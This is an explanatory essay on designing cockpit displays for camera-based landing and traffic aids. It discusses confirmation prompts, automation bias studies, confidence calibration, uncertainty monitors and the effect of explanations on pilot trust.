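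A designer can use more than one threshold. The display could draw a pale box at a low threshold and sound an alert only at a high one, because a pale box is easier to ignore. The shaded boxes in the pilot study partly followed this approach, and their success with the false detection is the best evidence for it, but the same design also raised workload. The threshold could also be lower near a busy airfield, where a larger share of the boxes will be right.

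The hardest thing to show is what the system has missed. A screen without boxes looks the same whether the sky is empty, the software has overlooked an aircraft, or the aircraft is outside the camera's view. However, the designers do know which areas the camera covers. A forward-facing camera that covers 60 degrees, for example, leaves out five-sixths of the horizon. A small plan of the surroundings could shade that area and mark the distance beyond which the software rarely finds a light aircraft.

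None of these experiments tested such a display, and their results suggest different answers about whether it would help. In the NASA study, the people watching the automation looked harder once they knew there was something to look for, and the runway was an obvious place to look. The pilots in the aircraft-counting study learned that an aid had made an error, but not where the next aid would make one. Shading would tell them where to look. It could also do harm if pilots treated the unshaded part as already searched, because a detector can miss aircraft there too. Even in its own tests, Ellenrieder and colleagues' detector missed 23 per cent of the aeroplanes in its pictures. A fair trial would include unmarked aircraft in both the shaded and unshaded parts, because pilots might find more of them in the shaded part only by looking less at the rest.

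## When should the system wait for the pilot to confirm?

A pilot can ignore a box on a screen. But if the system gives guidance only after the pilot accepts the box, a pilot who ignores it gets no guidance, and answering takes time and attention that he also needs for flying. Whether the system should ask for confirmation depends on how often pilots catch a wrong detection, how long they take to answer, and what happens if they don't answer.

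### Consent and objection

Researchers call confirmation "management by consent". Under the opposite rule, "management by exception", the system acts by itself unless the pilot objects. *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, covered both rules and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

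A landing meets the first two of those conditions but not the third, so the survey doesn't show which rule pilots would want for landings. The pilots' wish for control also doesn't show that asking for their consent gives them control. In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, and a pilot who misunderstands the automation can easily agree to something they don't want.

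The two rules differ most when the pilot says nothing. Under consent, a busy pilot who misses the prompt gets no guidance and, in good visibility, lands by eye. Under management by exception, the software starts guiding the pilot towards whatever it has found. The first outcome is safer for a landing aid in visual conditions, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous option when a system has detected an aircraft on a collision course.

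### What pilots agree to without noticing

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots can judge what they are agreeing to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are a controller's instructions permitting a change of route or height. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have spotted.

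In some conflicts, called goal conflicts, the clearance itself was wrong for the situation. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In other conflicts, called implementation conflicts, the automation carried out a clearance in a way the pilot did not expect or want.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these misses to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

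*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a problem that could easily arise with parallel runways. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to the runway alongside, the old limits still apply. Pilots often miss the deletion because they mostly check for the changes they expect.

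A pilot who accepts a box on the right-hand runway could run into the same problem. He has compared the box with the view and correctly answered yes, but if his answer also reloads the approach and clears the altitude limits, he has agreed to changes the box does not show. The prompt should therefore list these changes, for example "Guide to 12R, delete altitude limits". A separate prompt for the deletion might be even better.

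Pilots can miss information even when it's on the screen. In a simulator study Olson completed in 1999, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed one of the errors still missed it. Olson blames the layout, which was full of similar-looking numbers. A box on a river would be much easier to spot, but the consequences of accepting it may well be shown on a page like that.

The same study tested a system that loaded clearances into the autopilot's controls automatically. Pilots using it were less likely to notice the error when told to "descend" to an altitude above them, apparently because they were less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working properly. The captain at Melbourne likewise suspected a fault when his aircraft levelled off.

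In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect the system's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience in service to replace it. Pilots with high trust in controllers detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in automation. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so are less able to predict what it will do. Making pilots more suspicious of a landing aid may therefore not make them better at checking it.

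### How confirmation becomes a reflex

A pilot who almost never sees a false box learns to accept boxes after a glance, as in the runway example earlier. If he also has to confirm each one, he comes to press the button as a routine step in starting the guidance.

Pilots are likely to get more used to accepting the software's proposals as it improves, so better software may reduce errors by less than its designers hope. In an invented example, the software proposes the wrong runway on 10 approaches in 1,000, and the pilot catches eight of these errors and misses two. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1 in 1,000, but the pilot, now used to accepting, catches only 40 per cent of errors and so misses 0.6 per 1,000 approaches. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the number the pilot misses has fallen only to about a third. Experiments suggest that people accept wrong proposals even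 when the contrary evidence is in front of them.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one such experiment, in which 80 undergraduates did a simple flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

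Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Each time, they could have seen the mistake by looking at another part of the same screen.

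The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Correct responses rose by about 11 on the 88 events it handled properly and fell by about six on the other 12. That tradeoff is worthwhile if every event matters equally, as it did in the laboratory. It may not be in an aircraft, because pilots can easily recover from most small slips but perhaps not from lining up with the wrong runway.

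Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots trained on modern screen-based cockpits flew scenarios in which the automation missed events or gave false cues. When the pilots later explained their decisions, some "remembered" evidence that had not been there. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes pilots who justified shutting down an engine by recalling several signs of a fire, none of which had been present.

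These false memories make it hard to find out whether a confirmation works. If an airline asks its pilots whether they compare the box with the runway before accepting it, they might sincerely say yes when they do not. Tracking where they look would be more reliable.

### What has been tried against it

Skitka tested whether reminding people to check would help in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, the researchers told some crews that they could check the instructions, others that they must, and a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. The aid again gave six wrong instructions.

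| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and this is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias made a statistically significant difference. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person had a detectable effect, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Even the best-trained group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. None of the measures reduced the number of events people missed when the aid did not alert them.

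The result for "Verify" is evidence against confirmation prompts, which are much the same but add a button. People in this experiment already had to press a button to carry out each instruction, and when an instruction was wrong, they usually pressed it anyway. However, they were students doing an artificial task with nothing at stake, and the tracking took up much of their attention. A pilot looking at the runway he is about to land on has more reason to check, and a runway is far easier to recognise than what the students had to check.

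A second pilot may not add much protection. Olson notes that crew members catch relatively few of each other's errors with automation because they share much the same picture of the situation. If both pilots look at the same box on the same screen, the second is likely to be misled by whatever misled the first. It might help if one pilot checked the box while the other looked only out of the window and named the runway in sight.

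Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that encouraging the feeling would reduce errors, because careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Similarly, students in Skitka's first experiment who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors, but this is also only a correlation.

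A designer could instead ask for the pilot's own judgement first. Before the camera can see the airport, the pilot would mark the intended runway on a plan, and the software would later compare its detection with his choice. The box could not influence his choice, because he would already have made it. Neither of Skitka's experiments included this approach. The nearest evidence in aviation is the diversion study, in which pilots who chose an airport without a recommendation seemed more likely to think of the traffic at Hanover.

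The method adds a task to every flight, and the pilot's own choice can be wrong. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R" in the flight computer. According to Olson, the computer matched this to another beacon, roughly 100 miles in the wrong direction, and turned the aircraft nearly all the way round. The crew took almost a minute to realise what had happened, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. Software that treats the pilot's choice as final would repeat this kind of mistake, so the system should also challenge a choice that makes no sense.

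Comparing independent answers from the pilot and the software would also let the system start guidance without a prompt when they agreed and ask only when they differed. A pilot who saw a prompt on one approach in a hundred would have good reason to read it. This would fail if the pilot and the software made the same mistake, but an ordinary prompt would probably not catch that either.

### The time available

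At 90 knots, a light aircraft takes 68 seconds to fly the stretch in which Daedalean's system gives guidance, from 2 nautical miles to 0.3. If the software finds the runway only at 1 mile, as it nearly did on the last evening approaches in Florida, 28 seconds remain. In that time the pilot has to do two sets of things. To answer the prompt, he must:

- notice it
- find the same runway outside
- check that it is the one the controller has assigned
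- press the button.

To land, he must:

- bring the aircraft onto the centreline and glide path and keep it there
- control the airspeed
- finish setting the flaps and, on some aircraft, check that the wheels are down
- listen to the controller
- look for other aircraft and for anything on the runway
- decide whether to continue or go around.

Suppose answering takes 10 seconds. The table gives the time left for guided flight and the height the aircraft loses in that time on a 3-degree path.

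| When guidance starts | Seconds left at 90 knots | Height lost (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| At 2 miles | 68 | 541 |
| At 1 mile | 28 | 223 |
| 10 seconds after the runway appears at 1 mile | 18 | 143 |

The seconds lost to waiting need not make the flying much harder. An aircraft that is half a degree too high at 1 mile is about 53 feet above the path. To reach the path by 0.3 miles, the pilot has to descend at about 590 feet a minute if guidance starts at once, or about 650 if it starts 10 seconds later, compared with a usual rate of about 480. A competent pilot can manage either correction.

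The effect on his attention is greater. For those 10 seconds he looks back and forth between a screen and a runway, so he has less time to notice a falling airspeed or a truck. Time pressure is also likely to make him check the box less well. Mosier reports that pilots diagnosing a problem under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and reached less accurate conclusions. They normally took longer when indications conflicted, which is sensible, but a pilot with 28 seconds has little time for that. An airliner at 140 knots would cover the same distance in 18 seconds, so a 10-second answer would leave its pilot eight seconds.

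The system should therefore ask the pilot to confirm the runway earlier in the flight. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the software can list the runways in view while the aircraft is still cruising. A pilot who has chosen from that list, or through the flight plan, doesn't need to confirm his choice at 1 mile. If the system first detects a runway that late and it isn't the one he chose, I think it should show the mismatch and withhold guidance. Asking him to choose again would take up time he needs for landing, and in visual conditions he can land without the guidance.

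### When seconds count

Some warnings leave too little time to ask the pilot a question at any stage. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and shows them on a display. Mosier describes the display as shapes that change colour, with red and green zones that show the pilot which way to steer. The crew usually see another aircraft on the display first. If it comes too close, the system alerts them to it, then tells them to climb or descend only when the danger is close.

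Terrain warnings follow a similar sequence. Modern systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and colour the high terrain ahead on a screen. They give a caution first and then, if the aircraft keeps heading towards the terrain, the command "Pull up". Crews train to obey this command at once, because a pilot who first works out which mountain caused the warning may not have enough time left to avoid it.

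Pilots have another reason to obey a collision-avoidance system, which is that the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot looking out of the window cannot see what the other crew has been told to do, so checking for himself could lead him to choose the wrong manoeuvre. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They descended, and so did a Boeing 757 whose crew were obeying their own system. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

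The case for these commands depends heavily on how often crews disobey them, which one accident can't show. False alarms can make crews less likely to obey, through the cry-wolf effect. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, write that frequent false or unnecessary alarms can lead people to switch a system off. A camera-based traffic detector with the error rates discussed earlier would be a poor basis for commands, since most of its marks could be false.

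The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters doesn't rely on the pilot to comply. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system, which uses no neural network, entered service in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023.

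The system waits until a pilot would already have pulled up. This keeps it from interrupting intentional low flying, and a pilot who hasn't acted by then probably either hasn't seen the ground or can't respond. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. They also chose a manoeuvre simple enough for pilots to understand, which may matter more than a detailed display because there is no time to read one. Hobbs and Li advise balancing how much such systems show, since too much explanation can distract pilots or make them trust the system too much.

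Even so, trust in such a system can be fragile. In one study of it, a pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single mistake. The 13 lives saved are strong evidence that it works when needed, but a full assessment would also count the needless manoeuvres.

### What a right to object requires

A system can also announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the pilot stops it, which is a middle course between asking and taking over. This saves the pilot a button press on every correct proposal, but he still has to notice the wrong ones. He will often interrupt a system that was doing the right thing if he objects as soon as something looks odd, but it may be too late if he waits until he is sure. A countdown gives him a fixed time to decide, but a distracted pilot may not see it start.

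A pilot's objection also has to take effect. At Nagoya in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode during the approach. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots pushed on the controls to descend, but the design did not let them override it that way. They did not understand what the autopilot was doing or how to stop it. As Olson describes, the nose rose almost to vertical and the aircraft stalled, killing 264 people.

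Disconnecting the autopilot would have been the right response there, but often a pilot wants to correct the automation and keep using it. In one of Olson and Sarter's earlier surveys, more than 75 per cent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and far fewer concerned taking over manually. A landing system that has locked on to 12R when the pilot wants 12L should therefore let the pilot switch runways easily, as well as turn the guidance off.

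### Merlin's "Authorize"

The American company Merlin Labs is testing a system that requires the pilot's consent for some actions but not others. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan. The software used a language model to interpret a mock air traffic controller's spoken instructions and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. Test pilot Matt Diamond said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course.

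Answering aloud leaves the pilot's hands and eyes free. If Diamond could also hear the controller, he could compare the instruction with the turn the system proposed, without relying on the software. A heading the system misheard would then be easy to catch, provided the system displayed or read out the heading before he answered. The check would be less useful if the controller had made the mistake, or if the system did something else along with the turn.

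If the pilot confirms every action with the same word, saying it could easily become a reflex. Merlin could require him to include the heading, as in "Authorize two-three-zero", much as pilots already repeat instructions to controllers. He would then have to take in the number before confirming. This would help most if he got the number from the radio, because he could read a wrong number off a screen as easily as a right one.

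Later in the flight, the system flew the final approach to touchdown, adjusting the controls for a slight crosswind. No pilot could approve each adjustment separately. Hobbs and Li write that human approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route, while supervision suits decisions that come too fast for approval. A single flight will need both, because turning to a new heading is a discrete action, while holding the centreline in a crosswind takes continuous adjustment.

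The company says it has made hundreds of test flights, and it has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to eventually bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft. The flight CNN joined was a demonstration, so it can't show how often a pilot would authorise a wrong turn. In a useful trial, the mock controller would give one heading and the software would propose another, late in a busy flight, after the pilot had already said "Authorize" dozens of times.

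### Which rule to use

Asking the pilot to confirm makes most sense when he has time to check, can see evidence that does not come from the software, and will be safe if he fails to answer. Choosing a runway several miles out in clear weather meets all three conditions. Telling the pilot what to do is better when delay is dangerous and he can still act, particularly if he cannot see everything that matters. It can make sense for the system to act without asking when it makes small adjustments that the pilot can easily reverse, or in the last moment before a crash, when he has evidently not responded.

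| Situation | If the pilot does nothing | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a runway several miles out | He lands by eye | Ask |
| Turning to a heading the controller has given | The aircraft stays on its old course for a while | Ask, naming the heading |
| Small corrections along an accepted path | The aircraft drifts off the path | Act, with an easy way to disconnect |
| Unexpected runway found at 1 mile | He lands by eye or goes around | Show the mismatch and withhold guidance |
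| Another aircraft seconds away | The aircraft may collide | Command |
| Ground seconds away and no response | The aircraft crashes | Act |

The second row depends on the surroundings. Staying on the old course is harmless over open country but may be dangerous near a mountain or in busy airspace. If the system only waited for "Authorize" there, it could leave the aircraft heading toward danger while the pilot dealt with something else. The system should repeat the request more insistently as the time to turn runs out.

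If one aircraft uses several rules, a pilot may forget which one applies. A pilot who is used to giving consent may assume that the aircraft will not turn until he approves, when it is about to turn unless he objects. This would be a mode surprise, as described earlier. Designers can reduce the risk by tying each rule to a type of action, so that a new runway always requires consent, for example. Pilots would find it harder to keep track of the rules if the system changed them according to its own estimate of how busy the pilot was.

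## Should the display say how sure the system is, and why?

Pilots who have to confirm a runway could save their most careful checks for the doubtful boxes if the display showed which ones were doubtful. Designers can add three kinds of information to a box:

- a confidence level, the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right or how far off it might be ("Runway, 90 per cent")
- an out-of-distribution warning, which means that the picture is unlike those the engineers had in mind when they built and tested the system ("Too dark")
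- a reason, which gives some of the grounds for the result ("Two parallel runways in view").

A box can be wrong even when its confidence score is high or the reason given for it is true. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a network could behave in any way on a picture outside the range it was designed for, so a high confidence score on such a picture is no more reliable than the box itself. The reason "long, straight and paved" would still be true if the system had mistaken a taxiway for a runway.

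### Four networks and their disagreement

Daedalean's Visual Landing System uses four neural networks to measure the runway's outline. They have the same design and training data, but each began training from different random settings, so they differ slightly. For every picture, each network estimates the six numbers that determine the aircraft's position and orientation, and how far off those estimates are likely to be. The software averages the four sets of estimates, then calculates a total uncertainty from the networks' error estimates and from how much the four sets differ.

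The spread is meant to reflect difficulty in the picture itself, such as a distant or hazy runway that even a good network would find hard to measure. Gaps in the training should show up as disagreement between the networks. Networks trained on plenty of similar pictures should give similar answers, but on an unfamiliar picture each has to extrapolate, and their answers tend to diverge.

For a single measurement, each of the four networks gives an estimate and a spread. The square of the total uncertainty is the average of the squared spreads plus the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. In an invented example, the networks measure the angle between the runway's two sides, and each reports a spread of 0.3 degrees.

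| Picture | Four estimates (degrees) | Average | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20.0, 20.2, 19.8, 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar | 20, 23, 17, 20 | 20.0 | 2.14 |

Both rows have the same average, so the screen would show the same blue outline for each, even though the uncertainty is more than six times larger in the second. To show the pilot the difference, a designer could draw the outline as a band that widens with the uncertainty, or blur the guidance needle.

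Such a band would not reveal a mistake that all four networks share. They may make the same mistake because they have the same design and training data, and if they agree, the uncertainty stays low. Balduzzi and colleagues cite research in which networks trained from different random starting points made different mistakes, but they say that a full assessment would have to study this for their own networks. The total uncertainty also leaves out errors that arise after the networks have run, such as those caused by a wrong runway width in the database.

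### What "90 per cent" has to mean

A pilot can use a confidence level only if it is calibrated, so that boxes marked 90 per cent are right nine times out of ten. Engineers can check this by grouping test results by score and counting. Suppose they find this:

| Score on the box | Boxes | Really runways | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| 70% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

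If boxes marked 90 per cent are correct only 70 per cent of the time, a pilot will expect one in ten to be wrong when three in ten are. A simple fix can be to display 70 per cent whenever the network's score is 90. This does not make the network better at finding runways, but it lets the pilot judge how carefully to check each box.

Calibration holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose a detector gives some boxes a score of 90 per cent, and is right about 95 per cent of them by day and 70 per cent at dusk. If four-fifths of those boxes in the test came from day flights, the average is 90 per cent, and the engineers will report that the score is well calibrated. But at dusk, three in ten of those boxes will still be wrong. Pilots are also most likely to rely on the score at dusk, because they can see less.

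A perfectly calibrated confidence score may still be of no use to the pilot. If 90 per cent of all detection boxes are right, software that prints "90 per cent" on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help the pilot find the wrong boxes. For that, it has to be lower on the wrong boxes than on the right ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

For measurements such as height, calibration means the true error falls within the stated uncertainty about two-thirds of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this by dividing each error by the uncertainty their software gave. The errors were mostly smaller than the stated uncertainties implied, especially when all four networks worked together, so the system overstated its uncertainty. This surprised the team, who would have expected four such similar networks to agree too closely. They suggest the networks may be somewhat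 unstable.

Too little confidence is also a risk, because pilots will learn to disregard the system's uncertainty warnings if it marks good outlines as doubtful or withholds guidance it could have given. The miscalibration also varied. The estimates were biased on runways not included in training, and the errors departed from the expected pattern mostly at the extremes. Pilots most need warning of large, rare errors, but these are also the hardest to calibrate for because a test contains so few of them.

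### "I wasn't built for this"

Balduzzi and colleagues describe two kinds of monitor for pictures outside the system's range. One uses conventional software to measure properties of the picture, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and rejects the picture if any falls outside set limits. This monitor can also use a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is within the system's operating limits. The other adds up the networks' uncertainties on a common scale and rejects the picture if the total exceeds a threshold, such as a high percentile of the totals seen in training.

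The choice of percentile matters because a threshold at the 99th percentile would make the monitor reject one ordinary picture in a hundred, or about one every 17 seconds at six pictures a second. If the monitor uses total uncertainty, it may also reject pictures that are merely hard, such as those of a distant runway. The team mentions using disagreement alone instead, which should respond less to difficulty and more to unfamiliarity.

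The conventional checks are more informative for the pilot because each one measures something with a name. If brightness is out of limits, the display can show "Too dark", and he knows that the problem will get worse as the evening goes on and that his own eyes may still be good enough. A high uncertainty total doesn't identify a cause, but it may still catch problems that nobody thought to measure. For the network that draws the outline, one important kind of out-of-distribution picture is a false detection passed on from the runway finder. A working monitor might therefore have rejected the river with two bridges.

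When the software's confidence estimates can't be relied on, I would remove the number and the guidance from the display and show the cause of the warning. A very low confidence level, such as "Runway, 20 per cent", would be less clear because it suggests that the estimate is reliable and the evidence for a runway is weak.

Pilots can also come to take warnings of this type less seriously over time. On the evening approaches in Florida, for example, the system still gave guidance after the sun had sunk below the limit set for it. A pilot who flew those approaches with "Too dark" on the screen would have seen the system work anyway, and might pay less attention to the warning when it really was too dark. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting the limit where performance starts to fall, which requires testing past that point.

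### When graded alerts help

A graded alert has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", while an ordinary alert is only on or off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The graded alerts helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to the load on their attention.

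Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with on-off ones while people also did a second task. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and did better at both tasks. Some could also check the alarms against the raw data. Checking improved their response to both types of alarm, but it worsened their performance on the other task only when the alarms were on-off. A pilot is in a similar position, able to compare a box with the view outside but also busy flying the aircraft, and the grade helps the pilot choose which boxes to check.

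Showing more levels of certainty does not always help. In the 2007 experiment on cockpit traffic alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did no better with three levels than with two. One possible explanation is that an extra level is only useful if it would change what the pilot does. The pilot can accept a runway box after a glance, compare the outline carefully, or ignore the system and land by eye. Three levels would cover those responses, so he would not need the hundred that a percentage provides.

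The best evidence that showing a system's confidence helps pilots comes from research on icing, where an earlier aid had left pilots worse off than no aid. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with a decision aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence, updated as they flew. This second group stalled less often, judged the aid's accuracy better and were more willing to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. The last result suggests that a low confidence level prepares pilots to change their minds.

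The closest evidence on image boxes comes from the traffic experiment, in which shading by confidence helped pilots reject a false box, although the researchers had set the shades by hand. Shading can help only if the pilot has other information to judge by. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked members of the public to predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence led them to rely on its predictions more selectively but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that any gain in accuracy depends on people knowing things the AI doesn't. A pilot usually has such knowledge when checking a runway in daylight, but may not when looking for distant traffic.

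### An outline or a heatmap?

Engineers often explain an image network's result with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced it. Balduzzi and colleagues made theirs by blurring a square eight pixels wide, recording how much the computed pose changed, and repeating this across the whole picture. Red marks the areas where blurring made a large difference.

The networks were most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon, not to the surrounding fields. At Buochs in Switzerland, however, the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer. In a companion test, the team blurred either the whole runway or everything except the runway. Blurring the runway nearly always caused larger errors. The team marked the exceptions for further study, including eight seconds of one approach at Brno in the Czech Republic.

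These tests are useful on the ground. If the networks had learned to use a neighbouring runway or a landmark found at only one airfield, the tests could have exposed it before anyone relied on the system elsewhere. Balduzzi and colleagues add that such techniques give evidence that a network uses the right features, but don't guarantee that it will do well on new runways.

In the cockpit, a heatmap would be much harder to use than an outline. The pilot can check an outline by comparing it with the runway's edges. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered to the network, and he can't tell by looking out of the window which ones should have. Red on the horizon might look like a fault to him, though the horizon is useful for working out which way the aircraft is pointing. Red on the runway's edges might reassure him, though a network can use the right pixels and still measure them wrongly. He would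 also have four heatmaps to read, because the team made separate ones for height, distance and the vertical and sideways deviations. If the square moves one pixel at a time, each picture needs about 12,500 blurred copies, which is manageable in an office but would be a great burden on an aircraft whose camera takes six pictures a second.

Experiments with other image networks give little reason to expect that heatmaps help people catch errors. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation, including heatmaps, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the network's answers even when the answers were wrong, and did not help them reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

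The evidence for outlines is weaker than the argument for them, because the Florida flights did not measure how far the outline must be off the runway's edge before a busy pilot notices. An experimenter could easily measure this by shifting the outline by known amounts on a simulated approach and recording the smallest shift that pilots reject while flying. If pilots reliably reject only shifts that correspond to height errors of hundreds of feet, the outline is a good way to check which runway the software has found, but a poor way to check where the aircraft is.

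### More trust, or better-placed trust

Many studies of explanations measure whether people trust the system more. For safety, it matters more whether they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Suppose pilots accept 80 per cent of an aid's correct proposals and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and that these figures rise to 95 and 60 per cent after the designers add reasons. On a trust questionnaire, this would probably count as a success. Yet the gap between the two rates has narrowed from 40 to 35 percentage points, so by that measure the pilots have become slightly worse at telling correct proposals from wrong ones.

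In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated detector. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector. When the researchers explained why the detector might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted.

*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) came closer to testing the difference with pilots. The study used NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that recommends runways to an aircraft in trouble by estimating the risks of the route, approach and landing. Twelve commercial pilots worked through six diversions on a computer, rating each option for safety and ranking them all from best to worst. They saw the basic data alone, the data plus the estimated chance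 of landing successfully at the first attempt, or both plus reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

In three of the diversions, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger was seriously ill. The planner's ranking was a poor guide in those cases, and a pilot who trusted the planner appropriately should have departed from it. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

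| What pilots saw | Planner had the relevant facts | Planner lacked a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Data and chance of success | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Data, chance of success and reasons | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Adding the chance of success made pilots agree more often where the planner had good information and no more often where it did not, as intended. Adding reasons seems to have made them agree more often in cases where they should have resisted. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. But neither column's changes were statistically significant, and with 12 pilots the jump to 0.42 could easily be due to chance or the particular scenarios.

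If the effect is real, it is easy to explain. The reasons concerned weather, approach and runway. They could all be correct, but they left out the passenger, and a list of correct reasons does not draw attention to what is missing. A runway display could mislead in the same way. If the system had detected the wrong one of two parallel runways, "Edges and threshold markings found" would still be true.

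Trust was significantly higher with the version that gave reasons than with the basic data, and all 12 pilots preferred having the reasons. One said they had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed. The researchers had to explain in training that a 34 per cent chance of success, meaning a landing at the first attempt, did not imply a 66 per cent chance of crashing, since the pilot can usually go around. A percentage shown alone on a runway box would be similarly unclear, because pilots would not know which event it referred to.

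### What pilots stopped checking

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a later study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), used the same planning method in a more realistic setting. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find landing sites for six aircraft at once, under time pressure. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended a runway for each aircraft, again with no explanation, with a chance of success, or with a chance of success and reasons. The researchers recorded what the pilots looked up and how much they trusted the planner.

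Pilots trusted the system more when it showed a recommendation's chance of success, and more still when it also gave reasons, but they checked its recommendations less. With no explanation, they looked at the weather reports or approach charts behind 62 to 65 per cent of the recommendations. When they saw the chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so for only 28 to 44 per cent. Adding reasons to the chance of success made little difference to how often they checked.

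Some of this was a sensible use of time. When the planner gave a high chance of success, pilots looked into other airports in about 38 per cent of cases, down from 74, but they still did so about three-quarters of the time when it gave a low one. They therefore put more effort into the risky aircraft, as a graded alert should encourage. But they also checked the underlying data less often for the risky aircraft, which is less comfortable. They seem to have accepted the planner's estimate of the risk and doubted only whether it had found the best option.

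The experiment couldn't show whether the pilots were right to accept the planner's recommendations. Every recommendation was the best available by the planner's own estimate, so there was no planted mistake for them to catch. The paper's abstract reports that pilots agreed with the planner more as the explanations became fuller, but the effect was not statistically significant, and agreement was high throughout. In an interview afterwards, one pilot proposed what he thought was a better way for the planner to make decisions, but it was effectively the way the planner already worked, so reading the explanations had evidently not taught him how it chose.

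The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, originally to help crews choose an alternate airport in an emergency. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extends it to routine flights, where it reports conditions such as turbulence ahead or a crosswind over the limit at the destination. Eighteen pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator. Nine could open pages with explanations, including the source of the data and the system's confidence, and the other nine could not.

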